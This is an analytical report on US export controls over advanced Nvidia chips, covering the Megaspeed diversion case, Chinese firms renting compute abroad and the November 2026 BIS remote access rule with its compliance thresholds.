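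In September 2026 the governments extended the truce by two months, and BIS extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule on the day the suspension was due to end. As of early December 2026 the rule is not in force. It will return after 10 January 2027 unless BIS acts again, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), and China's pause on its rare-earth controls runs to the same date. BIS has not changed the rule's text, so exporters can work out which customers it would cover. Whether the rule returns probably depends more on the trade talks than on how well it would work.

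### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that runs AI data centres in Southeast Asia, is harder to classify because its recorded parent, Swiftdata, is also in Singapore. On those records, the headquarters test would not cover it. But Megaspeed was once an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, which draws on a New York Times investigation. In October 2025, Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China.

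Shilov dates the unit to 2023, but Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, traced the company in Singapore's register to 2015, when it was called 7Road International. The existing company probably changed its name and business in 2023.

The main dates come from Liang, The Straits Times, Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) and The Business Times' *英伟达芯片审查风波中，阿里巴巴与Megaspeed的融资联系经由新马子公司被追踪* (2026).

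| Date | Event | Type of record |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 7Road International starts in Singapore | Company register |
| March 2023 | It becomes Megaspeed, and Huang Le Limited takes ownership | Company register |
| November 2023 | Swiftdata, a new Singapore company, becomes the sole owner | Company register |
| 18 June 2024 | Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, pledges equipment to Apex | Company records |
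| 2024 | US authorities open an investigation | Joint US government statement, November 2026 |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department asks Nvidia for its sales records | Same statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | Same statement |
| October 2025 | Singapore police confirm their own investigation | Police statement |
| 18 November 2025 | Nvidia baseboards from Megaspeed reach Speedmatrix | Shipping records |
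| 23 November 2026 | BIS puts Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List | US rule |

Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang, ran Megaspeed from March to November 2023. Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg count that Liang cites. That made Megaspeed Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

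The pledge of June 2024 connects Megaspeed with Alibaba. Speedmatrix gave Apex security over computer and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights in return for a loan. Apex could claim those assets if Speedmatrix did not meet its obligations. The arrangement was still active on 11 November 2026. Because Apex has a Chinese parent, it would probably have needed a US licence to take over any advanced chips.

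In May 2026 Culper Research, an American investment firm, alleged that Alibaba might have sent billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's Nvidia purchases. Culper had bet that Nvidia's share price would fall, so it stood to gain if investors believed the allegation. The company records confirm the link between Apex and Speedmatrix, but they do not show that Alibaba paid for all those chips.

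Deliveries within the group continued after Nvidia's no-sell decision. The baseboards, circuit boards that hold several GPUs, arrived at Speedmatrix five months later. Megaspeed may have bought them before June 2025, or from a server maker instead of Nvidia. The delivery still shows that a manufacturer's refusal to sell has little effect on goods already in the supply chain.

Much of the attention Megaspeed received in November 2026 came from Alice Huang's relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned on 12 November and returned on 23 November. Reports that she had links to the Chinese government are unproven, and Beijing denies them. The relationship justifies asking how carefully Nvidia checked Megaspeed, but it is not evidence of where the chips went.

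### What the Entity List decision established

The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reports that on 23 November 2026 BIS gave as its reason a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced computing products. That is a judgement about risk, not a finding that diversion occurred, and BIS did not identify any diverted products or recipients.

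BIS did not need to prove a crime before listing the seven companies, because the Entity List exists partly to stop shipments before the government can do so. For a compliance officer, the lack of proof makes little practical difference, because supplying the companies with any goods under the EAR now requires a licence that BIS will normally refuse. A bank deciding whether an old loan to Megaspeed financed a crime should be more careful, since the listing does not establish that.

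Alibaba called the listing of Apex a mistake, said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and promised to pursue all legal options. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. On 12 November it announced that it had hired an American law firm to count all its GPUs and check its compliance. The count could be valuable, because Megaspeed's strongest possible defence is to show that the chips are still in Southeast Asia.

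Some critics thought the listing was too weak. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, pointed out that BIS had not added the Footnote 4 label, which extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. He argued that without it the listing would hardly affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, since TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that a separate foreign direct product rule already covers advanced chips worldwide, so the missing label matters mainly for weaker chips.

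The list may also omit PT Megaspeed International Indonesia, which is 99 per cent owned by Megaspeed. Shipping data show this subsidiary and Speedmatrix as the main recipients of Megaspeed's goods. The Straits Times counts three Malaysian, three Singaporean and one Thai company on the list and none in Indonesia. But one of the Malaysian entries is "PT Megaspeed International", and PT is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company, so a supplier would have to check the address in the rule itself. If BIS did leave the subsidiary out, the Affiliates Rule would cover it automatically, but only once that rule's suspension ends.

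### Nvidia hardware in Shanghai

Four days after the listing, Bloomberg reported that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, were in a Shanghai data centre with links to Alice Huang. Shanghai Shuoyao, which was active at the site, had offered a rack of 72 chips as collateral for a 96 million yuan loan. The bank's filing with Chinese regulators included the rack's serial number. Reporters entered the number in a public warranty database and traced the rack to the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Gigabyte would not say who had bought it.

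Shuoyao says it provides services to Megaspeed as part of an ordinary business relationship. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site* reports that Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed itself had sent hardware to the site. The filings are good evidence that restricted chips reached Shanghai, but much weaker evidence of who moved them.

### TSMC's chips in Huawei's products

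An intermediary can also order chips that have not been made yet. If a chip designer misleads a foundry such as TSMC about how powerful a chip is or who it is for, the foundry may break export law without knowing it.

This seems to have happened with Huawei, which had been unable to order from TSMC for years. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a TSMC-made chip inside. TSMC traced a matching design to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying the company. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. Hawkins describes a 2024 case in which TSMC made millions of processors for a company that gave them to Huawei. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* cites the episode as an example of how shell companies and intermediary designers get around the rules.

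Since 2023, BIS had told foundries such as TSMC to be suspicious of any chip or assembly that combined more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory, but this warning sign was easy to miss. In its January 2025 foundry rule, BIS (2025) explained that a designer could order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have a separate packaging company build it into a more powerful product, which the foundry would never see. Some contracts also stopped foundries from studying the designs closely enough to judge a chip's power.

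The 2025 rule therefore reversed the presumption, and BIS now treats certain advanced chips as controlled unless the designer or packaging company has BIS approval, or the designer meets other conditions, such as being headquartered in Taiwan or another trusted place and having no Chinese parent. The day the rule took effect, BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added 14 Chinese and two Singaporean entities to the list, and Sophgo was among them.

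The end of the Diffusion Rule also caused a problem for the foundry rule, under which BIS presumes that a chip is controlled. A controlled chip going to a customer in Singapore needed a licence only because the Diffusion Rule had extended the licence requirement worldwide. Saif Khan, who worked on both rules in the Biden administration, argued that the foundry rule lost much of its force when BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. The BIS official who spoke to Hawkins denied this. The May 2026 guidance did not directly address the point, and BIS returned to foundries in its November 2026 rule.

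### Signs in ownership

According to the law firm O'Melveny, BIS published a list of warning signs for sales of advanced chips in May 2025, with checks that sellers should make. A seller could have found several reasons to ask questions about Megaspeed long before then.

By November 2023, Singapore's public company register showed that Megaspeed, formerly 7Road, had changed owners twice in eight months. Tan Yong Pong became a director on the day Alice Huang left the board, and he is now the only director of both Megaspeed and its parent. A sole director is common for holding companies in Singapore and proves very little. It is more unusual for a company that buys billions of dollars of equipment, because such a company would normally have investors who want a say in how it is run.

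The offices were another sign. When reporters from The Straits Times visited Megaspeed's office in October 2025, they saw no activity, and another tenant said it had always been empty. In November 2026 they found an interior design firm at Swiftdata's registered address, and one of the firm's founders had never heard of Swiftdata. Many companies register at an address where nobody works, and data centres need few office staff. But a seller could easily have discovered the empty office by visiting.

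### Signs in finance

The pledge to Apex was probably the best warning available in public records. From June 2024, anyone searching those records for Speedmatrix would have found a lender that needed a US licence to buy the same equipment. When a lender is also a likely user of the equipment, a seller should ask whether the loan is a disguised purchase, though the lender may simply want interest. The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that Alibaba was one of the main customers of Megaspeed's cloud business.

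Private records that Reuters later obtained strengthen this suspicion. Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* describes a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Apex for 615 computing systems, and an order for 440 Blackwell systems worth $1.52 billion. Both come to roughly $3.45 million per system, so Apex's deposit per system was about the same as the price of a system in the other order. That would be a very large deposit for a customer that was only renting. Apex may have paid for the hardware while Megaspeed held it.

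Another possible explanation is that Megaspeed, which had no long credit history, needed a big customer's money before it could order anything. The records also do not identify who used the systems or show that any hardware went to China. A seller in 2024 could not have seen these documents, but it could have asked Megaspeed where the money was coming from.

### Signs in orders

Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days in 2023, according to IBTimes UK. Megaspeed's purchases then grew very fast for a company whose previous business was related to games. Fast growth was normal in AI in those years, so it justifies checking a customer but not refusing to sell to them.

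A more useful check is whether the destination data centre has enough power for the order. At $3.45 million each, Apex's 440 systems were probably full racks of 72 chips, which would need about 73 megawatts at the rate of power use Humain reported for its B300s. Very few data centres in Southeast Asia could supply that much extra power at short notice, and those that could are easy to identify. A buyer with a real project should be able to name the site and produce its electricity contract.

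In 2024 Megaspeed showed investors a picture of its largest data centre, which it said was in a "specific area" of an unnamed country. The picture was a drawing of the Shanghai project where the Blackwell rack later appeared. Megaspeed has not answered repeated questions about this. This is the hardest sign in the case to explain innocently, and a supplier that asked for the address would have learned a lot, even if Megaspeed had not answered.

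Orders by related companies can also look odd when compared. MSFusion, another Malaysian subsidiary, was dormant at the end of 2024. Eight months later it agreed to pay 263 million ringgit (about $65 million) for land in Johor to build a data centre. The purchase fits a growing business, and it may be the most reassuring evidence, since a company that only wanted to pass chips on to China would have little use for a building site in Malaysia.

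Customs descriptions are worth checking against the value of the goods. In May 2025, Shanghai Kezhan, another company at the Shanghai site, received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia that the paperwork described as "storage chassis", which are normally cases for disk drives. Kezhan later disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips at the site. Divided among 32 machines, $11 million is about $344,000 each, which is a plausible price for a server with eight H200s but very high for a case of disks. This does not prove that the shipment contained those servers.

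Serial numbers are the best way to settle such doubts, because a manufacturer can match each one to its first buyer. A seller could require customers to report the serial numbers and locations of their servers after delivery, and check a sample in person. That would have helped establish whether Speedmatrix's chips were in Malaysia, but not who was using them. If Megaspeed had replied that Alibaba was renting them there, many lawyers at the time would have accepted that answer.

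## Tracing computing power that is rented, not bought

Lawyers would have accepted that answer because renting out computing power doesn't involve moving chips. The servers stay in Malaysia, the customer uses them from Beijing or Hangzhou, and customs records show only the original delivery. An official tracing a rental has to rely mostly on contracts, loans and company accounts.

### The steps of a rental

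INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, was using about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta by November 2025. According to The Wall Street Journal, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server manufacturer in Silicon Valley. Aivres sold 32 racks of 72 chips for about $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telephone company, which rented them to INF Tech. Tom's Hardware reports that the chips were operating in Jakarta, though PC Gamer describes them as having reached China.

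The Chinese server company Inspur, which the United States blacklisted in 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent. Nvidia was still able to supply Aivres because a sale to an American company inside the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent.

Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres had found INF Tech as a customer, according to Fudzilla. The order matters because BIS has since 2023 restricted chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. A provider that buys servers with one Chinese customer in mind is easier to accuse under that wording than one that buys them for general use and later rents some to a Chinese company.

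The company that signs the lease is often a subsidiary. ByteDance rents chips in Norway through Spring, a Singapore company. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* reports that Alibaba gained access to Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia through a Singapore shell company under a Cayman Islands company that Alibaba owns. Apex, which lent money to Megaspeed's subsidiary, fits the description of that shell company.

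The customer then usually sends its data to the chips over a network. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) describes four engineers who instead flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips. The engineers had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and the training program, because major changes would be harder once the data had left China.

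The Malaysian government said it was checking the reports, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The trip did not appear to break any law. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data-centre company GDS, told Asia Times that American rules restricted shipments of chips but not the movement of data or trained models.

A trained model is much smaller than the data used to train it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a single drive. Officials would have little chance of noticing it on its way back to China.

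When a customer rents whole servers, it installs its own software, so the provider mainly sees electricity use, network traffic and faults. These can still indicate what the customer is doing, because a large training run keeps most of the chips busy for days or weeks, while use of a service that answers users' questions varies with the time of day. Cloud companies generally say they do not monitor customers' work, partly for privacy, but Tan points out that they have the technical means to do it.

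Some providers have also promised to monitor how their chips are used. Nscale, the British company that rents the Norwegian chips to ByteDance, has a $105 million loan from the Australian bank Macquarie that requires it to monitor the chips' use and report anomalies, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). If a provider tells an official that monitoring is impossible, the official could ask to see its loan agreements.

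### Why lawyers thought renting was lawful

The usual legal argument for renting rested on two letters from BIS. In October 2008 BIS received a request to explain how export rules applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) answered that a company providing computing capacity does not ship or transmit goods, software or technology to the user, so the service falls outside the EAR. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

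This answer had limits. A provider that sent controlled software or unpublished technical manuals to its customer would be exporting them. Americans still needed a licence for any service that they knew would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. BIS also warned that its answer relied on the facts in the request, including a statement that the provider could not see what program the customer was running.

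In the letter, BIS also decided that any limits on who could use an exported computer still applied after the owner put it into a cloud service, even though the service itself was outside the rules. It made an exception for services that spread work over many machines, where nobody could tell which machine a user was on. That exception fits the cloud services of 2009 much better than a modern AI lease, where the provider may set aside particular racks for one customer for years.

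BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to programs that a customer uses on a provider's server without downloading them. Because the customer sends in data and gets processed data back, BIS found that no software was exported, though it said technology might be. This was true even when a foreign government agency used encryption software that it would have needed a licence to buy. DeButts (2014), writing for other trade lawyers, called it the third BIS opinion on cloud services and thought the three together gave providers a complete picture of how to serve foreign customers lawfully.

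The two letters are about the service and do not settle whether a seller may export chips to a data centre when it knows that a Chinese company will use them. BIS can therefore argue, without contradicting the letters, that its 2023 rule already covered some rentals.

But before November 2026, BIS did not act as if it believed this. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let it license remote access, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the agency thought it needed a new law. In summer 2026, BIS enforcement staff began listing countries where Chinese companies used Nvidia chips remotely, which The Next Web called unusual because remote access was not illegal. Nvidia said publicly that the rules allowed clouds outside the controlled countries. The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the earlier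 controls did not stop data centres from renting to customers in China.

A provider that relied on the letters before November 2026 therefore has a good defence. That defence is weakest when the provider ordered the hardware for a particular Chinese customer, as Indosat reportedly did.

### Deals with public numbers

All of the deals below whose chips are known exceed the 12 million aggregate TPP at which the November 2026 rule starts to apply.

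| Customer | Provider and location | Chips | Status in early December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indosat, Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell | In use by November 2025 | Wall Street Journal investigation |
| ByteDance | Nscale, Norway | 2,304 B200 | In use | Nscale's filings for a US share listing |
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | About 36,000 B200 | Planned, with financing in doubt | Wall Street Journal sources, company registers |
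| Tencent | Datasection, Japan and Australia | 15,000 B200 | Agreed by December 2025 | Financial Times report, and a filing that does not name the customer |
| Tencent | Nscale, Indonesia | About 6,000 GB300 | Due in early 2027 | Financial Times sources and internal documents |
| Tencent | Oracle, Southeast Asia | About 100,000, type unknown | Cancelled | Financial Times sources |

The evidence for the Norwegian deal is the strongest because it comes from company filings, and a company that misleads investors in a filing risks being sued. Nscale's filings do not name ByteDance, but a supporting document lists Spring as a significant customer, and Spring provided 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale would therefore have fallen far short of Nvidia's reported minimum of 51 per cent non-Chinese business that year, though it has since signed large contracts with Anthropic and Microsoft.

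In early December the Financial Times reported more business between Nscale and Chinese companies. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance* puts the total at 30 megawatts or more, worth about $3 billion, including Tencent's lease in Indonesia and ByteDance's use of a data centre in Iceland. Nscale has also held talks with Alibaba.

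Aolani has been renting H100 servers in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported plans for 500 more racks for ByteDance, worth about $2.5 billion, which Aivres would supply and Aolani would own and operate. Aolani told the newspaper that it then had roughly $100 million worth of hardware, so the new cluster would cost about 25 times as much. It was not clear who would pay, according to *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* in Tom's Hardware.

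Like Apex's deposit with Megaspeed, that raises the question of whether the customer is in effect paying for the hardware. Aolani says its customers do not own the chips or have any claim on them. ByteDance also has plausible uses for the chips outside China, since it earns about a quarter of its revenue abroad and has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. But under the headquarters test, those uses would not have helped ByteDance buy the same chips itself.

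In September, Aolani (2026) announced a further agreement with Nvidia. It expected to install 22,000 GPUs in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, bringing its total to more than 48,000. The other 26,000 or so are fewer than the 36,000 planned for ByteDance alone. The ByteDance plan may have shrunk by then, Aolani may not have counted all of it, or some of the 22,000 may be for ByteDance. The announcement also mentions revenue sharing and credit support. If Nvidia is providing these, it has a stake in who rents the chips as well as who buys them.

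Tencent's deal in Japan and Australia can be partly checked. Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* reports that Datasection, a Japanese data-centre company, disclosed a three-year contract with an unnamed customer at $3.09 an hour for each B200 chip. At that price, 15,000 chips would cost $1.22 billion over three years, close to the $1.2 billion that the Financial Times reported for Tencent's deal. The match makes the size credible but does not confirm that Tencent is the customer, since the newspaper may have calculated its figure from the same filing.

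Alibaba and ByteDance are the biggest customers of data centres in Southeast Asia. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that they were training their latest large models there. Tan thinks they relied mainly on the chips there for their most advanced models. No one has published how many chips either company used for training, so it is hard to say how much worse their models would have been without them.

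Tan also counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. Some may never have obtained it, so these requests are weaker evidence than contracts would be.

### Renting from American cloud companies

Chinese companies have also rented from the largest American providers. The Information reported that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure were offering Nvidia servers outside China to Chinese companies, including AI start-ups. In January 2025 Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, said on the ChinaTalk podcast's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle and Google. Patel follows the industry closely, but no contract or filing backs up his remark.

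Tencent's lease with Oracle was the largest known deal. It covered about 100,000 chips in several data centres for five years and cost $7 billion, with 30 per cent due in advance, according to The Straits Times' *China's Tencent leases 100,000 chips from US tech firm Oracle* (2026). That is about $1.60 per chip per hour, roughly half of what Datasection charged for a B200. According to Tom's Hardware, the price fits the older H100 or H200 better, but neither company has named the chips.

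Oracle has since cancelled the contract. Business Standard's *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* relays a Financial Times report that US officials had raised concerns with Oracle, and that officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had visited Tencent and asked it to support Chinese chips. The remote access rule did not exist yet, so the $7 billion deal was probably legal. If the report is right, pressure on an American provider was enough to end it. A Malaysian or British provider might have been harder to persuade.

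Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the United States. Tan thinks this is probably happening but finds much less information about it than about rentals in Southeast Asia. One reason may be that Chinese companies avoid US cloud providers because American intelligence agencies can legally collect information on foreigners from them. Buying chips for use in the United States also leaves fewer records, since it requires no export licence and creates no foreign customs entry. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that such rentals are rare.

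More such cases may appear now that renting in Southeast Asia is harder. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times reports that Chinese AI companies are exploring data centres in the United States and Europe through local companies without obvious links to China. Industry insiders told the newspaper that these arrangements would be risky and that clusters big enough to train a new model would be hard to find.

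### What host countries gain

Governments in Southeast Asia mostly welcome these data centres, whoever the customers are. When Indosat launched an AI venture, Zankore, in August 2026, Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, said the country could serve the wider region as well as its own needs. Zankore is to have about 200 megawatts of capacity in the first half of 2027 and eventually 1 gigawatt, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indosat launches Zankore by Indosat to serve Asia-Pacific's AI demand* (2026). INF Tech's cluster would need about 5 megawatts at the rate of power use that Humain reported, so Zankore's first stage would be about 40 times as large. The lead investor is Ooredoo, the Qatari telecoms group behind Indosat, whose chief executive told Fortune (2026) that the project grew out of Indosat becoming Nvidia's first cloud partner in Indonesia.

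Other companies are building in Indonesia too. Firmus, an Australian company, plans a 360-megawatt site on the island of Batam with access to 170,000 Nvidia chips through 2028. It expects customer contracts worth $30 billion, according to *Nvidia-backed Firmus will build a 360MW AI data centre in Indonesia* (Stanciuc, 2026). BDx, a Singapore company, has started on a 640-megawatt campus in West Java.

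Some of the money goes to companies owned by the host government. BDx has secured its grid connection from Indonesia's state electricity company and is negotiating with a state water company for hydroelectric power, according to The Business Times' *Singapore's BDx starts construction of 640 MW AI data centre in Indonesia* (2026). BDx also says the campus will let Indonesian companies and government agencies run AI within the country. How much they benefit depends on how much capacity is left for them. BDx has not disclosed its customers, and Tan expects Chinese companies to use much of the region's new computing power.

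A host government that strictly enforced American limits would give up some of this business and accept American authority over buildings on its territory. Malaysia has acted mainly on the hardware. In July 2025 it introduced a permit for sending advanced American chips out of the country, and in November 2026 its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Power figures could help to catch diversion, because chips that have left the building stop using electricity there, but they would not identify a customer logging in from China.

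### Lenders and long contracts

Most rental companies can't afford the chips outright, so they borrow heavily. In February 2026 Nscale signed a $1.4 billion loan from Pimco, Blue Owl and other investors, who can claim its GPUs if it fails to pay. City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit* reports that the money is for hardware linked to signed customer contracts, and that Nscale can draw it in stages as it installs the machines. Because chips lose value quickly, the customers' payments protect the lenders better than the chips do.

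Datasection bought servers containing 5,000 B200s for $272 million, or $54,400 per chip. At $3.09 an hour, a chip rented out all the time earns that back in about two years, not counting the cost of the building, electricity, staff or interest. A lender would therefore want the customer to stay for well over two years.

Many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have signed contracts for five to seven years, according to Tan. A provider that drops such a customer loses the income meant to repay its loan. The customer may also have a lot of money at stake. Tencent, for example, would have paid Oracle about $2.1 billion in advance. The host country may already have committed land and grid capacity to the site. All three have a reason to oppose a sudden ban, and a government that wants one can expect requests for compensation or delay.

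How much they would lose depends on whether the provider can find another customer. In 2026 that was fairly easy. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in August that the company could resell its existing orders at a profit of more than 30 per cent, and Oracle reported that customers were renewing at prices about 20 per cent higher on average. In that market, a provider that lost its Chinese customer might even earn more from the next one. The market could weaken, though, if many providers in Malaysia and Indonesia lost their Chinese customers at once.

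Lenders now have to consider legal risk as well as the price of chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises anyone who owns, operates, finances or supplies a data centre outside the United States to check its customers for Chinese ownership or control. The US government has changed its chip rules several times since 2022, so they could change again during a five-year lease signed in early 2026. Lenders and compliance officers can check the lease's clause on changes in the law to see who bears the loss if the provider has to cut the customer off.

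## Testing a deal against the US remote access rule of November 2026

The change in the law that those lease clauses provide for came on 19 November 2026, with the remote access rule. Since then, a data centre outside the United States has needed a BIS licence to rent large numbers of advanced American chips to a Chinese company. The rule is an interim final rule, which means that BIS put it into force at once and may revise it after reading public comments.

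The rule mostly uses "SI" in place of "AI". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains in a footnote that an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The chips and their technical thresholds are unchanged, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

The main control is a new section of the regulations, § 744.24. To test a deal against it, an official has to establish which chips are involved, where the data centre is, where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, how much compute the customer can use, and what the seller knew. If any of these puts the deal outside the control, § 744.24 does not require a licence, though other parts of the rule may.

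### The chips and the data centre

The control covers the advanced chips that BIS classifies under 3A090, the servers and assemblies under 4A090, and related software and technology. It also covers products whose classification number ends in ".z". These belong mainly to another category, such as encryption equipment, but also meet the thresholds for advanced chips. The control does not cover separate high-bandwidth memory.

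The place of manufacture rarely matters. BIS kept its worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so an Nvidia chip made at TSMC's factory in Taiwan is covered, even after a Malaysian company builds it into a server. A reseller who knows about the restricted use also cannot rely on the de minimis rule, however small the American share of the finished product. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls this a "see-through" provision.

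The rule covers data centres in any country except the United States. ByteDance's 2,304 B200s in Norway fall under it just as a cluster in Malaysia would, although Norway is a close American ally. According to WilmerHale, the rule has no exception for American operators, so Amazon or Microsoft would also need a licence to serve a large Chinese customer from Frankfurt or Tokyo.

### The customer and the people it works for

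The control applies when the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, so renting through a subsidiary makes no difference. The Singapore company that signed for ByteDance's Norwegian chips has a parent in Beijing, so its rental counts as Chinese.

The control also covers compute that a provider supplies "to or for" such companies, so it applies to some customers with no Chinese owners. Holland & Knight quotes the preamble's passage on customers from elsewhere that train models for a company in a D:5 country, help to train them, or provide models to it. Suppose a Singaporean start-up with no Chinese parent rents 500 B200s in Japan to adapt a model for a bank in Shanghai. The rental would probably need a licence.

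The phrase about providing models is so broad that, read literally, it could apply to a French developer that trains its own model on rented chips in Sweden and then sells access to one company in China. BIS probably did not mean to require licenses for such ordinary software sales, but a cautious provider would want BIS to confirm that.

Lawyers also differ on the ownership test. BIS expects data centres to check whether anyone in these countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer, so that companies can't avoid the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) treats ownership or control as enough to bring a customer under the rule, while Greenberg Traurig describes the licence requirement in terms of headquarters alone.

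The difference would matter if, for example, a Chinese company sold most of its Singapore cloud business to that business's own managers. The new parent would be in Singapore, but the managers might still take instructions from Hangzhou. Until BIS clarifies the point, the safer course is to treat Chinese control as a reason to apply for a licence.

### Twelve million TPP

A licence is needed only if the Chinese companies get access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The hardware equivalent of this threshold comes from the National Law Review, not BIS.

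| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2.59 million | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3.89 million | 4 |

The result for the B300 rows depends on which published TPP figure is used. Three racks hold 216 chips, which total about 11.7 million TPP at 54,000 each. Ratios from Del Sozzo and colleagues imply about 56,000 per chip, which raises the total to 12.1 million. Someone judging a deal this close to the threshold should calculate TPP from the manufacturer's peak speeds instead of using a rounded table.

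The threshold is low compared with earlier American rules. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have given a buyer in a middle-tier country a yearly licence-free allowance more than twice as large. In May 2025 BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, whereas 223 B300s would need about half a megawatt at the power use Humain reported.

All the large deals in public records are far above the threshold. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan and Australia come to 540 million TPP, or 45 times the threshold. If the chips were split equally between the two countries and counted separately, each half would still be more than 22 times the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta, if they are B200s, come to 82.8 million TPP, about seven times the threshold.

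Smaller deals need more care, because BIS adds up the compute in linked data centres. These are sites whose networks let them share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. They can be far apart, since a digital link is enough. Suppose a Chinese customer uses 200 B200s at one site and 150 at another. If the sites are linked, the customer's total is 350 chips and 12.6 million TPP, and the provider needs a licence. If they are not, the sites are counted separately, at 7.2 million and 5.4 million TPP, both below the threshold.

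Cloud companies design the data centres in one region to work as a single service, so BIS would probably treat them as linked. The answer is less clear for two regions in different countries that share a customer login and some stored data but run separate jobs. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to work out whether BIS might combine them, and considers the method for combining sites a good subject for public comments.

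BIS also refers to access by "companies" in the plural, which suggests that a provider has to add up the computing power its Chinese customers use. Ten unrelated customers with 40 B200s each would then have 14.4 million TPP between them. The law firm Wiley describes the threshold in terms of access by a single entity, so the point is unsettled, and a provider that counts each customer separately is taking a risk.

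The length of the rental appears not to matter, because TPP measures speed, not total computation. A customer that rents 400 B200s for a weekend seems to exceed the threshold, while one that rents 300 for three years does not.

### What the seller has to find out

A seller needs a licence under § 744.24 if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go to such a data centre. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day explains, so a seller that strongly suspects this can't avoid the licence requirement by not asking.

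BIS now also expects the seller to ask how the data centre checks its own customers and to be able to pass on the answers. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes the seller knew about the restricted use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

Suppose a server maker is about to sell 1,000 B200s to a data centre in Osaka. It asks who will use them, and the data centre replies that its contracts forbid it to identify customers. The server maker now has presumed knowledge. It can apply for a licence, give up the sale or persuade the data centre to get its customers' consent to being identified. Many providers will probably add a consent clause to new contracts, since otherwise they may have trouble buying servers.

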